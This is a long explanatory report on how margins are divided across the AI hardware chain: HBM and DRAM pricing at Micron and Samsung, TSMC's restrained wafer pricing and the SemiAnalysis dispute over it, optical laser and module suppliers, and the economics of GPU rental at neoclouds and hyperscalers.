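The DDR4 price probably exaggerates the general rise, because makers have been moving production to newer standards, leaving DDR4 scarce. Evertiq reported that Micron's average DRAM price rose by a high-teens percentage in its latest quarter, while its shipments, measured in bits, grew by a mid-single-digit percentage. Its NAND prices rose by around 30% and its NAND shipments by around 10%. Higher prices therefore account for most of the revenue growth in both products. The research firm TrendForce, which 권 cites, expected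 prices to rise more slowly in the last quarter of 2026, by 10–15% for ordinary DRAM and 15–20% for NAND.

### How HBM tightened the whole DRAM market

HBM and ordinary DRAM are made on the same kind of wafer, in many of the same factories. Micron has said that HBM needs about three times as much wafer capacity as DDR5, the current standard for servers, to produce the same number of bits. It expects the ratio to rise with later generations of HBM.

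Part of the extra area goes to the connections. Electrical signals travel between the stacked chips through thousands of vertical holes filled with metal. These holes and the circuitry that lets HBM send so much data at once take up space that could hold memory.

Stacking also wastes chips. If each layer of a 12-layer stack has a 99% chance of working after assembly, only about 89% of the stacks work, because one bad layer can ruin the other 11. Makers can test chips before stacking them and build in some spare circuits, but they still have to process more wafers than the chips in the finished stacks would fill.

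Shifting production to HBM has a large effect on buyers of ordinary DRAM. Suppose the industry processes a million DRAM wafers a month and uses 100,000 of them for HBM. If it moves another 100,000 wafers to HBM, HBM output doubles, but output of ordinary DRAM falls by 11%. The total number of bits falls by 7%, even though every factory is still full. If buyers respond to price as weakly as in the earlier example, the price of ordinary DRAM has to roughly double.

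Newer manufacturing processes fit more bits on each wafer, which offsets some or all of this loss. Demand for ordinary server memory has grown too, because AI servers contain DDR5 or similar memory as well as HBM. SK hynix attributed its DRAM growth to HBM4, the newest generation of HBM, and to a sharp rise in server memory sales. HBM's use of wafers and the growing number of servers have therefore both contributed to the DRAM shortage.

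NAND prices have risen mostly because data centres need more storage. Micron's revenue from data-centre drives grew more than tenfold in a year to nearly $10 billion, over two-thirds of its NAND sales. HBM can't directly explain the price rise, because NAND uses a different manufacturing process. But it may have had an indirect effect, since a company that uses its money and clean-room space for DRAM has less of both for NAND.

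Phone, computer and car makers also pay higher prices during the DRAM shortage because they compete with data centres for the same wafers. Micron's data-centre units accounted for about 65% of its revenue growth over the year, so about a third came from customers that mostly make products other than data-centre equipment.

### Yearly prices for HBM, faster changes for ordinary DRAM

Buyers and makers usually agree in advance on HBM volumes and prices for a calendar year. A maker has to prove that its HBM works with a particular accelerator, and production takes months, so it wants a firm order before it starts. Ordinary DRAM prices have usually changed every quarter, or every month for some customers, and they change daily in a small spot market. Long-term agreements now cover a growing share of ordinary memory and may slow those changes.

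Yearly contracts limit HBM profits when memory prices rise quickly. Suppose a wafer holds 300 of the chips from the earlier example, which cost $6 each to make and originally sold for $10. The wafer costs $1,800 to make, and its chips sell for $3,000. If the maker uses the wafer for HBM instead, the maker gets a third as many bits, spends $2,500 on the wafer and stacking, and sells the HBM for $5,000 under a yearly contract.

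| One wafer | Revenue | Cost | Gross profit | Gross margin |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary DRAM, original price | $3,000 | $1,800 | $1,200 | 40% |
| HBM, yearly contract | $5,000 | $2,500 | $2,500 | 50% |
| Ordinary DRAM, price tripled | $9,000 | $1,800 | $7,200 | 80% |
| HBM, repriced to earn the same profit | $9,700 | $2,500 | $7,200 | 74% |

At first the maker earns twice as much from a wafer of HBM as from a wafer of ordinary DRAM. After the price of ordinary DRAM triples, it gives up $4,700 of gross profit on each wafer promised to HBM customers. When it negotiates the next year's contract, it will want nearly double the old HBM price, because it could use the wafer for ordinary DRAM instead. The shortage of ordinary DRAM, which HBM helped to cause, therefore raises the price of HBM up to a year later.

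HBM has a lower gross margin than another memory product that earns the same profit per wafer, because stacking adds to its cost. A lower margin therefore doesn't necessarily mean that a maker would rather sell the other product.

The 2027 contracts fit this pattern. Micron has already sold most of its HBM for that year at significantly higher prices, and 박 reports that Micron expects the profitability gap between HBM and ordinary DRAM to narrow. These higher prices are part of the cost Nvidia expects in its next fiscal year. If ordinary DRAM prices fell in the middle of 2027, the yearly contracts would instead protect HBM profits for some months, as long as customers kept to them.

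### Micron's margin by business unit

Micron's adjusted gross margin rose from 74.9% in the quarter ending February 2026 to 84.9% in the quarter ending May and 87.0% in the quarter ending early September. A year earlier, Micron's *Record fiscal Q4 and full-year revenue driven by AI data center growth* (2025) highlighted a forecast gross margin of just over 50%.

The results by unit for the quarter to 3 September 2026 combine revenue and gross margins from 财联社 with operating margins from Tom's Hardware's *Micron now has an 88% margin on consumer memory*.

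| Unit | Revenue | Gross margin | Operating margin | Operating margin a year earlier |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cloud memory | $16.3 billion | 83% | 76% | 48% |
| Core data centre | $18.0 billion | 90% | 85% | 25% |
| Mobile and client | $13.1 billion | 90% | 88% | 29% |
| Automotive and embedded | $6.8 billion | 84% | 79% | 20% |

The cloud unit sells memory to the largest cloud companies and includes Micron's HBM business. It used to be the most profitable of Micron's four units. In the quarter to May 2025 its gross margin was 58%, compared with 24% to 38% for the other three. It now has the lowest gross margin of the four.

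Between the May and September quarters of 2026, the gross margin of Micron's cloud unit stayed at 83% while its other units gained three to five points. The most likely reason is that HBM is priced yearly, so its prices change later than those of other memory. But the cloud unit also sells ordinary memory to very large buyers, whose bargaining power may have held its margin down. Micron doesn't publish a separate margin for HBM, so it's unclear how much of the difference the pricing delay explains.

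The 88% in the Tom's Hardware headline is the unit's operating margin, and its gross margin was 90%. "Consumer memory" is a loose description because the unit mainly supplies makers of phones and personal computers, and Micron decided in late 2025 to stop selling its Crucial memory modules to consumers. The 88% does not measure the profit on a module sold in a shop, where the retailer and the module's brand may each add their own margin.

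This unit does have the highest operating margin at Micron, as the headline says. It spends only about 2% of revenue on operating expenses, compared with about 7% in the cloud unit, which probably bears much of the research cost of HBM. This unit was the only one to ship less memory than in the previous quarter, yet its revenue grew by 14%, so its average price must have risen by more than that.

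Micron's core data-centre unit contributes more to the company's 87% gross margin than its mobile and client unit, which Tom's Hardware calls the largest contributor. Both units have a 90% gross margin, but core data-centre has $4.9 billion more revenue, so its gross profit is about $16 billion, against about $12 billion for mobile and client.

Micron forecasts a gross margin of 86.25% on revenue of $61.5 billion for the quarter to about the end of November. The margin would be slightly lower than in the previous quarter because the forecast implies that the cost of goods sold will rise by about 20% and revenue by 13%. Gross profit would still grow by nearly $6 billion. The forecast may be cautious, since Micron predicted 86% for the September quarter and reached 87%.

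### Samsung and Sandisk

Samsung publishes the revenue of its memory business but not its profit. Memory revenue was 140.7 trillion won in July to September 2026, more than five times as much as a year earlier, according to *삼성전자, 분기 영업익 100조 돌파…메모리 매출만 140.7조* (박, 2026). The whole chip division, which also includes Samsung's foundry and chip-design businesses, had revenue of 147.1 trillion won and an operating margin of 72%. Before the full results came out, 권 reported that analysts expected those two businesses to lose about 1 trillion won combined.

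Adding that loss back gives the memory business an operating profit of about 107.5 trillion won, or 76% of its revenue. The size of the loss hardly affects the margin, which would still be about 76% if the other businesses had broken even. Samsung's memory business therefore had a slightly lower margin than SK hynix but a larger total profit. Analysts thought Samsung's DRAM alone, including HBM, might have had a margin above 80%.

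High memory prices also hurt Samsung's phone, television and appliance division, which lost 0.8 trillion won on revenue of 52.1 trillion. 권 attributes the division's difficulties partly to the cost of memory. In the third quarter of 2023, by contrast, memory was losing money and strong sales of phones and displays kept the company in profit, according to Samsung's results as reposted by TechPowerUp (2023).

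Sandisk's margins swung the same way on NAND alone. Its adjusted gross margin rose from 29.9% in the quarter ending in early October 2025 to 51.1% in the next quarter. In January 2026 it forecast 65% to 67% for the quarter after that. Most of the year's price increases came later, so these figures understate Sandisk's current margin.

Sandisk's gross margin would have been about 80% by September if it met the middle of that forecast, its prices then rose 73%, as much as the NAND chip that 권 cites, and its unit costs did not change. This estimate is rough because Sandisk sells many kinds of drives and cards, and their prices don't all move with the price of one chip.

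Micron's results make such a margin plausible. Data-centre drives account for more than half of the revenue of its core data-centre unit. For the unit to reach a gross margin of 90%, the drives must have a margin above 80%, even if everything else the unit sells cost nothing to make.

Sandisk's factory costs are also largely fixed, although it shares its main factories in Japan with the memory maker Kioxia. Under their joint ventures, Sandisk has to pay its share of the fixed costs even when it orders fewer wafers in a glut. It gains from a price rise in the same way as Micron and SK hynix.

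## The foundry and the optical suppliers

TSMC manufactures most of the world's leading AI accelerators and cannot make enough of them. Memory makers raised prices very sharply in a similar shortage, but TSMC has raised its prices only slightly. Its gross margin was 66.4% in the quarter to September 2026, about 20 percentage points below Micron's. Optical suppliers also sell parts that AI data centres cannot run without, but their margins were lower than TSMC's in late 2025, the latest period compared here.

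### What sets a foundry's margin

TSMC names each generation of its manufacturing process by a size in nanometres, with smaller numbers for newer generations. Its 3-nanometre process brought in 33% of wafer revenue in the September quarter and its 2-nanometre process 8%. Each generation needs new factories full of expensive machines. TSMC plans capital spending of $60 billion to $64 billion in 2026, about 35% of its expected revenue.

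TSMC spreads the cost of most machines over about five years, so the margin on a process depends heavily on its age. Suppose a factory has $20 billion of equipment and can process 500,000 wafers a year. Depreciation is $4 billion a year, and all other costs come to $4,000 a wafer.

| Stage | Wafers a year | Depreciation per wafer | Total cost per wafer | Price | Gross margin |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
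| First year, half full | 250,000 | $16,000 | $20,000 | $25,000 | 20% |
| Full | 500,000 | $8,000 | $12,000 | $25,000 | 52% |
| After five years | 500,000 | $0 | $4,000 | $20,000 | 80% |

TSMC is now in the first stage with its 2-nanometre process. In July 2026 its chief financial officer, Wendell Huang, said the new process would lower TSMC's gross margin by three to four percentage points in the second half of the year, according to LSEG's *Q2 2026 Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Co Ltd Earnings Call* (2026). Factories outside Taiwan, which cost more to run, lower the margin by nearly two more points. Without these two effects, TSMC's September margin would have been around 72%.

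The overseas effect will grow as TSMC opens more American factories. On the company's October earnings call, Huang estimated it at three to four percentage points over the next several years. He forecast a company margin of 65% to 67% for the last quarter of 2026.

Full factories have more than offset these costs so far. TSMC (2025) reported a gross margin of 59.5% for the September quarter of 2025, and the margin was seven points higher a year later. TSMC also converts 5-nanometre machines to 3-nanometre work and moves some production steps between generations, so it gets more output from equipment it already owns, with less new depreciation.

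Yield, the share of chips on a wafer that work, affects TSMC's margin indirectly. A foundry usually sells whole wafers, so the customer pays for the failures. If a $25,000 wafer holds 60 large chips and 80% of them work, each working chip costs the customer $521. A rival with a 60% yield would have to charge $18,750 per wafer to match that. TSMC can therefore charge more per wafer than a foundry with a lower yield and still cost the customer less per working chip.

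Advanced packaging, which joins processors and memory, is a separate bottleneck. TSMC's main method is CoWoS. Packaging brought in slightly over 10% of TSMC's revenue in 2025, and management expected a low-teens percentage in 2026, according to Statementdog's *台積電 ADR (TSM) 2025 Q4 法說會逐字稿*. TSMC said in 2024 that packaging's gross margin was a little below the company average.

C.C. Wei, TSMC's chairman and chief executive, said in July that packaging capacity was so tight that it limited his customers' growth. He welcomed EMIB-T, a competing method from Intel, because a customer that can package more chips will buy more of TSMC's wafers. TSMC would give up some packaging revenue to sell more wafers, its main product. It still has a technical lead in packaging. Wei said in October that TSMC was already producing packages five times the largest area a lithography machine can print at once,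 and he believed no other company could.

New factories will take time to ease the shortage. In *TSMC 3nm, 2nm, and CoWoS stay tight*, Chen (2026) reported in September that Nvidia and Apple still took most of the advanced capacity, though Amazon's chip unit had obtained more 3-nanometre wafers. TSMC normally stops adding capacity to a process once it reaches its target, but it is now building or equipping four more 3-nanometre factories. Two should start production in 2027 and two in 2028.

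### How much TSMC is raising prices

According to *TSMC's pricing power stays intact as AI demand keeps fabs full* (Chen, 2026), Huang said in June that inflation and overseas factories had raised costs and that TSMC did not rule out moderate price adjustments. In July, Nikkei Asia reported increases of 5% to 10% for 2027. According to *TSMC Plans To Raise Semiconductor Prices By 10% In 2027* (Sohail, 2026), the increases cover both older and advanced processes, though it was unclear whether they included the 2-nanometre process.

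TSMC may charge customers more for capacity beyond their original volume. *TSMC eyes price hikes of up to 25% on chip production services* (Shilov, 2026) describes a reported premium of another 10% to 15% on extra capacity for high-performance chips, which include AI accelerators. This lets TSMC charge a scarcity price on the extra wafers without applying it to the whole order.

By November the reported increases were larger. TechSpot's *Wafer prices may climb up to 20% next year* (2026) says Taiwanese chip designers were receiving notices of price increases from 10% to more than 20%. Those figures are weak evidence of what Nvidia will pay TSMC, because they also cover other foundries and TrendForce expected the steepest increases on older, smaller wafers that AI accelerators do not use. In October, Wei said only that TSMC's pricing was flexible and varied with the technology and the place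 of production, according to 三立新聞網's *台積Q3法說／估全年營收成長44% 魏哲家曝晶圓定價* (2026).

If TSMC's costs didn't change, a 5% price rise would lift its gross margin from 66.4% to 68.0%, and a 10% rise would lift it to 69.5%. The growing cost of overseas factories would reduce the margin by one or two percentage points, and Wei says equipment prices are rising as well. To reach Micron's 87% at its current costs, TSMC would have to charge about 2.6 times as much.

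### The dispute over TSMC's restraint

The research firm SemiAnalysis thinks TSMC is charging far too little. In *AI Value Capture*, Nishball, Patel and Cheang (2026) argued that TSMC had made a strategic error by not raising prices significantly, and that it could at least demand larger prepayments. They expected demand for 3-nanometre wafers to exceed the factories' normal full capacity in the second half of 2026.

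Nishball and colleagues base their argument on who receives the money that TSMC forgoes. Memory prices had risen sixfold in a year, and one-year rents for Nvidia's older H100 GPU had risen 40% from their low in October 2025. They also estimated that Nvidia's GB300 system, in its best configuration, produced 17 to 32 times as much model output per GPU as an H100, but cost only about 70% more to own and run. TSMC's wafers made much of that gain possible, but AI developers, cloud providers and memory makers were collecting most of it.

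A moderate increase in TSMC's prices would hardly change the price the final buyer pays for an accelerator. Suppose TSMC's work accounts for $3,000 of an accelerator that sells for $40,000. A 20% increase would add $600, or 1.5% of the selling price. Across all of TSMC's products, a 20% increase would have added about $9 billion to its gross profit in the September quarter if customers had bought the same amount.

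In July, an analyst asked Wei why TSMC earned less than memory makers despite having fewer competitors. Wei said he was jealous of their 86% gross margin. But he said customers could not survive a sudden four- or fivefold price rise, and he did not want to squeeze them out of the market. He said TSMC needed enough profit to keep expanding, and called the company "very trustable".

Trust matters more to a foundry than to a memory maker because a foundry's customers commit years in advance. Wei says it takes about five years to choose a process, test designs on it, prepare capacity and reach high-volume production. He contrasted this with buying milk, where a dissatisfied shopper can try another store. If a foundry raises prices partway through, the customer has little choice but to pay, but it will remember the increase when it chooses a foundry for the next generation.

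TSMC's 2027 price increases could hurt smaller chip designers. TechSpot reported that the increases could cut Taiwanese designers' gross margins by four to five percentage points if they cannot pass them on, and that some might drop products. The danger seems much smaller for Nvidia, which has a 75% gross margin. TSMC could charge strong customers more while protecting weak ones, and the reported premium on extra capacity would do roughly that.

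Higher prices could also help TSMC's rivals. In June, Chen described market talk that Google might move some TPU production to Intel and that AMD might move some products to Samsung. *TSMC raises 2027 chip prices, giving Intel fresh pricing room* (Li, 2026) reports a discussion of whether TSMC's increases would let Intel raise its own prices. Higher TSMC prices would bring customers and cash to a foundry that is losing money on advanced chips and needs both to improve its yield.

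TSMC's expansion fits this concern, because low prices discourage rivals only if TSMC can supply the wafers. A customer that TSMC turns away has a reason to try Intel or Samsung, whatever TSMC charges. Wei said in October that he had no intention of leaving business to others. TSMC was even discussing using capacity at Terafab, a chip factory planned by Elon Musk's companies, on the condition that TSMC run it.

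Regulators might object if TSMC used its dominance to multiply its prices, and the company depends on governments for permits, subsidies and tariff treatment. This explanation comes from outside TSMC, and Wei did not mention regulators when he defended the company's pricing in July.

TSMC's managers discuss the risk of overbuilding in more detail than any other concern. Wei said he believed every customer's forecast, but "all the truth together is not a truth", because each customer expects to win business that they cannot all win. TSMC therefore discounts their forecasts and checks how their data centres are progressing. By October it was sending its own teams to American sites to verify construction and power supply. Unused capacity sharply reduces margins, as in the example above, where the half-full factory has a margin of 20% instead of 52%.

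TSMC's worry is a reason to build cautiously, but not to keep prices low. Low prices encourage customers to order more than they need, which makes forecasts less reliable. Prepayments would discourage speculative orders because customers would have their own money at risk, so on this point TSMC's worry supports SemiAnalysis's proposal.

Prepayments are valuable to TSMC because they commit customers and protect it against those that cannot pay. It does not need them as funding. It held about $126 billion of cash and securities at the end of September, and *The cost of over-concentration* (Chuang, 2026) reports that local banks were offering it deposit rates above its borrowing costs.

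东方财富网's *AI循环融资疑虑升温 台积电拟根据各公司信用额度供应产能* (2026) relays a November report from Taiwan's Commercial Times that TSMC sets a credit limit for each customer and wants cash for orders above it. Some customers reportedly have to pay in advance to reserve capacity. TSMC had not confirmed this, according to Faisal (2026), in *TSMC Says AI Chip Orders Haven't Budged*.

SemiAnalysis is probably right that TSMC could have charged its largest AI customers more in 2026, and the reported premium suggests that TSMC now thinks so too. Chen (2026), in *TSMC's chipmaking edge strengthens C.C. Wei's hand*, also found that suppliers heard TSMC assert its bargaining power more openly in October. But Wei's argument against memory-style price increases is a good one, because a DRAM buyer can return to a maker that overcharged it as soon as prices fall, while a chip designer that has moved to another foundry may not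 return for years.

### What an optical transceiver does

Electrical signals fade quickly in copper wire at the speeds AI systems use, so copper is practical only over a few metres. Longer connections use light. A transceiver is a module about the size of a finger that plugs into a switch or server. It turns outgoing electrical signals into pulses of laser light and incoming light back into electrical signals.

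Inside the module, a laser produces light and a modulator switches it on and off, or between several levels of brightness, billions of times a second. A detector receives light from the other end of the link. Most modules also contain a signal processor, a chip that corrects the errors high speeds cause. A common design for 1.6 terabits a second has eight channels of 200 gigabits a second each.

The laser is the hardest part to obtain. Many fast modules use an electro-absorption modulated laser (EML), which combines a laser and a modulator on one chip of indium phosphide. Indium phosphide is brittle, and its wafers are much smaller than silicon wafers. Lumentum, Coherent, Broadcom, Mitsubishi Electric and Sumitomo Electric are among the few companies that can make the fastest EMLs in volume.

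Lumentum said in November 2025 that demand for its EMLs exceeded its supply by 25% to 30%, and that it planned to increase unit capacity by about 40% over the following quarters. The shortage seems to have persisted, since an analyst on TSMC's October 2026 call described lasers for networking as fairly tight.

Module makers can partly avoid the shortage of indium phosphide with silicon photonics, which puts the modulators on a silicon chip. The laser can then be a simpler one that shines continuously and feeds two or more channels. These lasers still use indium phosphide, so the switch reduces the need for it but doesn't eliminate it.

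### Margins on lasers, modules and fibre

The optical chain has three main tiers. Lumentum and Coherent make lasers and other components. Innolight and Eoptolink, both Chinese, design and assemble modules, mostly with lasers from other companies. Corning makes the glass fibre, cables and connectors that link the modules. The figures below are for about July to September 2025. The companies have each reported several quarters since then, and their margins may now be higher.

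| Tier | Company | Gross margin | What else the figure includes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lasers and components | Lumentum | 39% (adjusted) | Modules, telecom equipment, industrial lasers |
| Lasers and components | Coherent | 39% (adjusted) | Modules, industrial lasers, materials |
| Modules | Innolight | 43% | Little outside optical modules |
| Modules | Eoptolink | about 47% | Little outside optical modules |
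| Fibre | Corning | 37% | Display glass, phone glass, other materials |

The companies with the scarcest part did not have the highest margins. One reason is that the figures for Lumentum and Coherent also cover slower-growing products, as well as factories that the telecom slump had left partly empty. Lumentum's adjusted margin rose to about 42.5% in the next quarter as the company sold more data-centre lasers, so its margin on those lasers was probably well above its average.

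Innolight and Eoptolink also do more than assemble modules. They were early with the fastest modules, when few competitors had passed customers' tests, and silicon photonics lowered the cost of their parts. Assembly needs less equipment than laser production, so their lead may be even larger in return on capital than in gross margin.

Corning's margin is a poor measure of how profitable AI fibre is because the company sells many other kinds of glass. Its optical business earned a net profit of about 18% of sales in the same quarter. Fibre can also run short during a building boom, because makers draw it from large glass rods and a new rod factory takes around two years to build. But fibre is a long-established product with several large makers, including Prysmian, Fujikura and China's YOFC.

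### Moving the optics into the switch

Co-packaged optics, which are built into the same package as the switch chip, would change how the three tiers divide the money. The electrical signal travels millimetres instead of crossing a circuit board, which saves power and often removes the need for a separate signal processor.

Module assemblers have the most to lose from switches with built-in optics. Each port on these switches needs one fewer plug-in module, and the foundry and packaging companies take over much of the assembly. Innolight and Eoptolink could still supply modules for the server end of the connection, or build the new optical parts, but they would be working for the switch designer instead of selling a finished product to the data centre.

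Co-packaged switches need different lasers from ordinary switches. Lasers fail more often when hot, so designers usually keep them in a replaceable unit away from the switch chip and bring the light in by fibre. These units need continuous lasers of much higher power. Nvidia said in 2025 that its co-packaged switches used a quarter as many lasers as ordinary ones. A laser maker would therefore sell fewer lasers at a higher price, and one that depends on EMLs could lose sales.

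Corning would probably gain, because the cables between buildings and racks remain and more fibre is needed inside the switch to carry laser light in and signals out. If designers later replace the copper wires between accelerators in a rack with fibre, the number of fibres would rise much further.

TSMC would gain too, because its COUPE technology makes the converter by stacking an electronic chip on an optical one. Wei said in July that production had started and that COUPE would become fairly important over the next few years. Part of the profit that now goes to module assemblers would go to TSMC and to switch designers such as Nvidia and Broadcom.

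Customers have reasons to adopt co-packaged optics slowly. A technician can replace a failed plug-in module in minutes, but a fault inside the package may require a new switch. Plug-in modules also follow common standards, so a buyer can make several suppliers compete for its orders, whereas with co-packaged optics it has to accept the optics that come with the switch.

### Why an indispensable part can earn less than memory

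A missing laser can keep a far more expensive system idle. Suppose a $40,000 accelerator needs three $1,000 modules, each containing eight $10 lasers. Doubling the laser price would add $240 to the cost of connecting the accelerator. A buyer facing a long delay would pay that, so laser makers appear to have as much room to raise prices as memory makers.

In late 2025 Micron's gross margin was still about the same as Eoptolink's, but it pulled ahead when memory prices multiplied. An optical supplier with a 40% margin would have to raise its prices more than fourfold to reach 87% at constant costs, and its customers normally expect to pay less each year for the same data speed.

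Competition explains most of this for modules. A large buyer can choose among Innolight, Eoptolink, Coherent and many smaller assemblers, and it usually approves more than one supplier for each design. An assembler can add a production line within months if it can get the parts.

The laser market is closer to the memory market, with few suppliers and slow expansion, but its buyers are more concentrated. A handful of module assemblers buy most of the fastest lasers on behalf of Nvidia and a few hyperscalers, which negotiate volumes and prices well ahead. Some customers pay for new capacity in advance, which gives them a further claim on the output. Phone, computer and car makers also compete for memory wafers, while a laser qualified for one company's module has no comparable outside demand to raise its price.

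Some of what customers pay for scarce networking equipment also goes to the company that resells it. Nishball and colleagues surveyed GPU cloud providers and found that neoclouds could pay twice as much as hyperscalers for Nvidia's SN5610 switch. Neoclouds often buy the complete network from Nvidia instead of combining cheaper parts. In one comparison, a neocloud's networking cost 94% more than a hyperscaler's, but this raised the total capital cost of the system by only 10%. The neocloud can afford that increase, and the extra money goes to the seller of the complete system.

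## Cloud providers: hyperscalers and neoclouds

The price cloud providers pay for accelerators includes the profit margin of every supplier earlier in the chain. Depreciation is usually the largest cost of renting out an accelerator, so providers' gross margin depends on how many years it will bring in revenue, which nobody knows at the time of purchase.

### From an hourly price to a gross margin

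For one accelerator over one year, the calculation is:

**Gross profit = (hourly price × hours sold) − depreciation − power − data centre − staff and repairs**

Nvidia sells the GB300, its Blackwell Ultra GPU, in racks of 72. Nishball and colleagues estimated in May 2026 that a GB300 system cost $37.40 per watt. Each GPU uses about 1.9 kilowatts, including its share of the rack's other parts, so it costs roughly $70,000. They estimated rent on a five-year contract at about $0.70 an hour per petaflop (a quadrillion calculations a second). A GB300 delivers about five petaflops at the precision they used, so it rents for about $3.50 an hour.

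Gerut (2026) reported in *CoreWeave CEO Michael Intrator cites 'sold out' capacity* that CoreWeave's near-term capacity was "effectively sold out" in August. The example assumes that the provider sells 90% of the hours, because machines fail and stand idle between customers, and that the GPU lasts six years and has no resale value. Electricity costs 8 cents a kilowatt-hour, plus 25% more for cooling, and data centre space costs $150 a month per kilowatt.

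| One GPU for one year | Amount |
|---|---|
| Revenue ($3.50 × 7,884 hours) | $27,600 |
| Depreciation ($70,000 over six years) | $11,700 |
| Power | $1,700 |
| Data centre space | $3,400 |
| Staff and repairs | $1,500 |
| Gross profit | $9,300 |
| Gross margin | 34% |

The next table changes one assumption at a time.

| Change | Gross margin |
|---|---|
| None | 34% |
| Provider sells 100% of hours | 40% |
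| Provider sells 70% of hours | 15% |
| Price falls 20%, to $2.80 | 17% |
| Price rises to $10.85 | 79% |
| Useful life of five years | 25% |
| Useful life of four years | 13% |
| Useful life of three years | −8% |

Almost none of the costs fall when a GPU is idle, so the provider loses money if it sells less than about 60% of the hours. A price cut does slightly more damage than an equal percentage loss of hours, because an idle machine uses a little less electricity. Unlike price and hours sold, the GPU's assumed useful life affects only reported profit, not this year's cash.

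EconoTimes' *B200 Implied GPU Rental Price Rises 4.7% as B300 Falls 5.7%* (2026) gives $10.85 as the implied hourly rent on 28 November for the B300, the same generation of GPU in a different server. Some longer deals are similarly expensive. EconoTimes reported that Google agreed in June to pay SpaceX about $30 billion to use roughly 110,000 Nvidia GPUs until June 2029. That is about $10 an hour for each GPU if all of them run for three years.

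Most providers earn far less than this because they signed their contracts earlier. CoreWeave expects to end 2026 with annualised revenue of $20 billion to $21 billion and more than 1.85 gigawatts of active power, or about $11 a year per watt. The GPU in the example earns about $15 a year per watt at $3.50 an hour and would earn $45 at $10.85. Older chips and sites that are still filling up lower CoreWeave's figure, but they can't account for a fourfold gap. The November rents mostly benefit providers with machines that are coming off contract or not yet committed.

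Providers will buy new machines only if they can charge high enough rents. Nishball and colleagues calculated that a neocloud would need $4.92 an hour for a Vera Rubin GPU on a five-year contract to earn 15.6% a year on the project, the same as on a GB300. At $8.00 an hour it would earn 38%. A 63% higher rent more than doubles the return because the machine costs the same.

### Why interest decides whether a neocloud makes a profit

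A hyperscaler can pay for many of its accelerators with profits from its other businesses, but a neocloud has to borrow. One neocloud can therefore make a net profit while another with the same gross margin makes a net loss because it pays more interest.

If the GPU's owner spends 10% of revenue on sales, engineering and administration, the $9,300 of gross profit leaves about $6,600 of operating profit. The owner has borrowed $56,000 of the $70,000 purchase price. In early November CoreWeave was discussing a loan tied to customer contracts at a yield of 7% to 7.5%, about half the yield on its junk bonds, according to *CoreWeave forecast rises as it rules out new unsecured debt for now* (Dina, 2026). At 7.25%, the first year's interest is $4,100, which leaves a pre-tax profit of $2,500. At 14.5%, roughly the junk-bond yield, the interest is $8,100 and the owner loses $1,500.

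CoreWeave's operating income was $207 million in the quarter to September 2026, about a quarter of its interest expense. Its debt grew from $35.1 billion to $46.9 billion during the quarter. The company forecasts interest expense of $1.05 billion to $1.15 billion for the last quarter of the year, and its annual forecast implies revenue of $4.7 billion to $5.0 billion for that quarter. To break even before tax that quarter, it would need an operating margin of about 23%, compared with under 6% in the September quarter.

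Some of this loss comes from growth. CoreWeave borrows to buy machines before customers start paying for them, so it is already paying interest on machines that won't bring in revenue until next year. A neocloud that stopped expanding would repay its loans out of rents and pay less interest each year. The losses don't show that CoreWeave's contracts are unprofitable, but they leave it dependent on lenders until the new sites are running. Its finance chief, Nitin Agrawal, told analysts that the parent company did not intend to issue more unsecured debt through 2027 at current yields, Dina reported. Customers' prepayments will cover part of the funding gap.

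CoreWeave's gross margin is a poor guide to its profitability because it excludes much of the company's depreciation and amortisation. CoreWeave (2026) reported revenue of $2,575 million and a cost of revenue of $879 million for the quarter to June, which gives a gross margin of 66%. Depreciation and amortisation came to $1,393 million, so at least $514 million of it must be recorded outside cost of revenue. Most of it is probably in "technology and infrastructure", which cost $1,507 million.

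Moving that whole line into the cost of revenue would cut the gross margin to 7%. That understates the margin, because the line also includes engineers who develop software. Moving only the depreciation gives 12%, assuming none of it is already in the cost of revenue. Both figures are well below the 34% in the example, which describes a machine that is already running and almost fully booked. CoreWeave was also paying for new buildings and machines that were not yet earning full rent.

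CoreWeave's adjusted operating margin has also come under strain, falling from 21% in the third quarter of 2024 to 16% a year later, according to its results on Business Wire. The margin fell to 5% in the second quarter of 2026 before returning to double digits in the third.

### What the large cloud companies disclose

None of the large cloud companies regularly publishes a gross margin for accelerator rentals alone. Amazon comes closest to isolating cloud profit, because it reports operating income for Amazon Web Services (AWS) separately from its retail business. AWS had operating income of $17.77 billion on revenue of $45.98 billion in the quarter to September 2026, according to Xinhua's *Amazon Q3 net sales rise 12 pct, net income declines* (2026). Its operating margin rose from about 35% to 39% in a year.

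Microsoft publishes revenue for Azure, its cloud platform, but not profit. *Microsoft's quarterly revenue rises 19 pct, net income up 32 pct* (Xinhua, 2026) reported that Azure's revenue rose 48% to $33.17 billion in the same quarter. Microsoft now includes Azure in a segment called Agents and Infra, along with Microsoft 365 and server licences. *微软 2027 财年 Q1 财报* (杨, 2026) gives the segment's operating income as $40.56 billion, which is 53% of its revenue. Supplying office software to one more customer costs very little, so Azure's margin is almost certainly lower.

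| Business | Quarter to | Revenue | Operating margin | What else the margin covers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AWS | September 2026 | $46.0 billion | 39% | Storage, databases, ordinary computing |
| Microsoft Agents and Infra | September 2026 | $76.8 billion | 53% | Office software, server licences |
| Google Cloud | December 2025 | $17.7 billion | 30% | Workspace office software |
| Oracle | November 2025 | $16.1 billion | 29% | All of Oracle, including databases |
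| CoreWeave | September 2026 | $3.7 billion | 6% | Almost nothing else |

The rows for Google and Oracle are about a year old, and both businesses have grown since. The table still shows that companies that sell more software along with their computing tend to have higher margins. CoreWeave, which sells little except accelerator time, has by far the lowest margin, but it is also much smaller and growing faster, so its product does not explain the whole difference.

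AI is changing Microsoft's cost mix. Its company-wide gross margin was 67.8% in the September quarter, about a point lower than a year earlier, according to 金融界's *微软(MSFT.US)Q1营收同比增长19%至近923亿美元 Azure收入大增48%* (2026). Over the same year, its operating margin rose from 48.9% to 49.8%. The two margins can move in opposite directions because depreciation on new data centres mostly adds to the cost of revenue, while sales and administrative costs have grown more slowly than revenue.

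Operating margin doesn't show how much cash a cloud business needs. Amazon (2026) reported a free cash outflow of $42.4 billion for the year to September, despite $168.3 billion of operating cash flow. Chief executive Andy Jassy still expects capital spending of $220 billion in 2026 (D'Innocenzio, 2026, *Amazon offers cautious view after disappointing 3Q results*).

### Oracle's disputed margin

The best-known margin figure for accelerator rentals comes from leaked internal Oracle documents, which The Information reported on in October 2025. According to the documents, Oracle made a gross profit of $125 million on about $900 million of revenue from renting out Nvidia-powered servers in the three months to August, a margin of 14%. It also lost nearly $100 million on rentals of Blackwell chips, then the newest.

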